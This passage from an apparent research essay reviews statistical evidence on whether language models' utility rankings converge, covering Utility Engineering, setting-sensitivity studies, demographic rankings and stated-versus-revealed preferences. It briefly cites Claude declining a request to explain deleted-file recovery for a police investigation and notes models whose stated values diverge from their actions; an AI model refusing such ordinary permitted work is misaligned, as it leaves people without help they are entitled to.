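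The correlation of 0.13 may also limit how much influence the obvious ranking can have. If a shared ranking makes up a share s of the variance in both vectors, their correlation is at least 2s − 1, the value when the remaining preferences are exactly opposite. A correlation of 0.13 therefore means that s is at most 0.57 for Sanders and Trump. Two ordinary models with s = 0.57 and nothing else in common would correlate at 0.57, so the obvious ranking could explain a good deal of similarity, but not correlations near 1.

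That limit applies to the convergence matrix only if the politicians' vectors cover the same 500 outcomes, which the paper does not state. Its example prompt asks "Joe Biden" to choose between saving the OpenAI model weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness, which suggests a general list of outcomes. But other comparisons with politicians in the paper use 150 policy proposals. A model playing Trump may also drop preferences that every model would keep when answering as itself.

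Those policy proposals offer some evidence that models also agree within a single subject. Mazeika and colleagues used principal component analysis to map politicians' and models' utilities for the 150 proposals, which covered areas such as health care and immigration. Most models occupied a small region of the map. Agreement about unrelated outcomes, such as those involving an asteroid or a kayak, can't explain this clustering because the set contains only policy proposals. However, the map's first axis carries 74 percent of the variance and separates left from right, so moderate differences between models look small beside the distance between opposing politicians. The map also includes only a selection of models and shows no trend by capability.

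A test within subjects would be more direct. Trhlik and colleagues provide a partial one, though they compared each model with itself in different settings, not with other models. Over all 50 of their outcomes, the rankings from two settings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. Within subjects it was usually a little lower:

| Subject | Average correlation | Least similar pair of settings |
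|---|---|---|
| All 50 outcomes | 0.96 | – |
| AI agency | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| The model itself | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The last column shows each model's lowest correlation, averaged over the five models. Agreement on the full list clearly overstated agreement about human life, where the outcomes differ mainly in which region's people benefit, but not about AI agency or world events. Correlations vary more on short lists, so some of the low values in the last column are probably due to chance.

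If comparisons between models follow the same pattern, mixing subjects would hide the most disagreement on the questions that most interest safety researchers. Zhou and Ackerman already have the data to check this. They fitted utilities for seven models separately in four subject areas, each with 136 to 168 outcomes, which is enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.07 in each area.

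### Different assumptions about the present

Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompt describes an observation about the world but not the state of the world before it, so each model can assume its own starting point. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to the observation that cancer has been cured. They report little distortion in practice, but say a common starting point would especially strengthen the convergence analysis.

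Centering and standardizing don't remove the effect of a model's factual assumptions, because each assumption changes the utilities of only some outcomes. Models trained on data up to different dates may disagree about the present, which would make their values look less alike than they are. Models trained on the same data may share an assumption, and this similarity in beliefs would look like a similarity in values. One remedy is to state the relevant facts in every prompt, for example that no general cure for cancer exists.

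The cause of convergence is also uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues suspect pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But the chat models they studied had all been trained further to act as assistants, and developers may train for similar answers at that stage. Their own experiment shows that further training can change utilities substantially. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 forced-choice questions with answers from a simulated assembly of citizens, its agreement with the assembly on other questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Comparing models before and after assistant training would show which stage makes them more alike.

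### Three models and fifteen demographic groups

*Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (2026) reports that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters converge on a common ranking of 15 demographic groups, a much shorter list.

Fifteen outcomes are enough to show that rankings are related. Two unrelated rankings of 15 outcomes have a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.52 only about 5 percent of the time. With three unrelated models, the average of the three pairwise correlations would rarely be above 0.3, so a high average would be good evidence that the models have something in common.

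Fifteen outcomes are too few to measure how much the models agree. If we treat them as a sample from a longer list, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.49 to 0.93, so the models could differ on many comparisons or almost always agree. Collecting more answers per pair would not narrow this interval, because its width depends on the number of outcomes.

A few groups can also produce most of the correlation. If all three models put the same three groups at the bottom but otherwise order the groups at random, the expected correlation is 0.48. If they agree only on which five groups belong at the bottom, it is 0.67. A useful check is to recompute the correlation without each group in turn, then without the top and bottom few together, to see whether it drops.

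Agreement among three models of nearly the same size cannot show that agreement grows with capability. Testing that would require models of different capability, ideally several at each level. The agreement may also depend on the prompt. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the human-life outcomes, which also compare groups of people, had the least stable ranking of any subject. For Qwen3-30B, the rankings from its two least similar settings correlated at only 0.42. A claim about demographic groups should therefore be tested in several settings as well as on several models.

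### Later evidence of disagreement

Tim's *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, which used a different kind of question, found that the value rankings of Claude and Grok were negatively correlated. It used 43,960 requests that Zhang and colleagues had written to make a model trade one value off against another. Claude had expressed the 3,302 values, such as "legal justice" and "copyright protection", in real conversations. A grader scored how strongly each response reflected the two values, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned the results into one ranking per model.

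Noise pulls correlations toward zero, so it is unlikely to explain a negative one. The fits for these models were also relatively good, with held-out accuracies of 85.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.1 percent for Grok-4. But a single difference between the models could affect many values at once. In Tim's example, Claude declined to explain how to recover deleted files for a police investigation, and the grader gave it 0 out of 6 for "experience sharing" and 2 out of 6 for "legal justice". If Grok complies with more such requests, the negative correlation may largely reflect how readily each model refuses.

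The result does not directly contradict the convergence matrix, which includes neither Claude nor Grok and is based on stated preferences between outcomes. But it does show that findings depend heavily on the questions asked. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0 percent of held-out choices in *Utility Engineering*, but only 63.9 percent in Tim's study. Each value in Tim's study appeared in about 27 requests on average, somewhat fewer than the 36 pairs per outcome in *Utility Engineering*, and the requests varied much more than a fixed forced-choice prompt.

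Tim's numbers also show why scale matters when comparing individual values. "Dramatic craft" has a utility of 1.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, where it ranks sixth, and 3.69 for Grok-4, where it ranks twelfth. Grok-4's number is about twice as large because its utilities are more spread out, not because it values dramatic craft twice as much.

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) compared how 11 open-weight models ranked the same pieces of information under several objectives, and agreement was moderate. Most correlations between models were between 0.20 and 0.60, but one model's correlations with the others were only between 0.09 and 0.22. Each model's evaluations were deterministic, so random variation in its answers could not have lowered the correlations. The models ranked information rather than states of the world, and the list included no catastrophes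 that would have made agreement easy.

Other work separates what models state from what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes research in which models' stated values agreed nearly perfectly, much more closely than people's, although the models often didn't act on those values. In its own experiments, models acted freely as agents, and their behavior diverged. It also cites Buchanan and Foster's finding that all the models they tested avoided risk in economic choices, but to significantly different degrees. Similarly, M1 and M3 share a ranking but differ in how strongly they act on it, and a correlation between stated utilities would not detect the difference.

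Agreement in a bare forced-choice prompt may also not carry over to other settings. Trhlik and colleagues found significant changes of rank between settings in 33 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive of their five models, and in 12 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive. The average change was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's changes were probably easier to detect because its answers were more consistent, so the gap in percentages is not good evidence that more capable models adapt their preferences more. The team has released its 1.2 million choices and the fitted utilities, so other researchers could check whether models that agree in a bare forced-choice prompt still agree in other settings, such as writing a news article.
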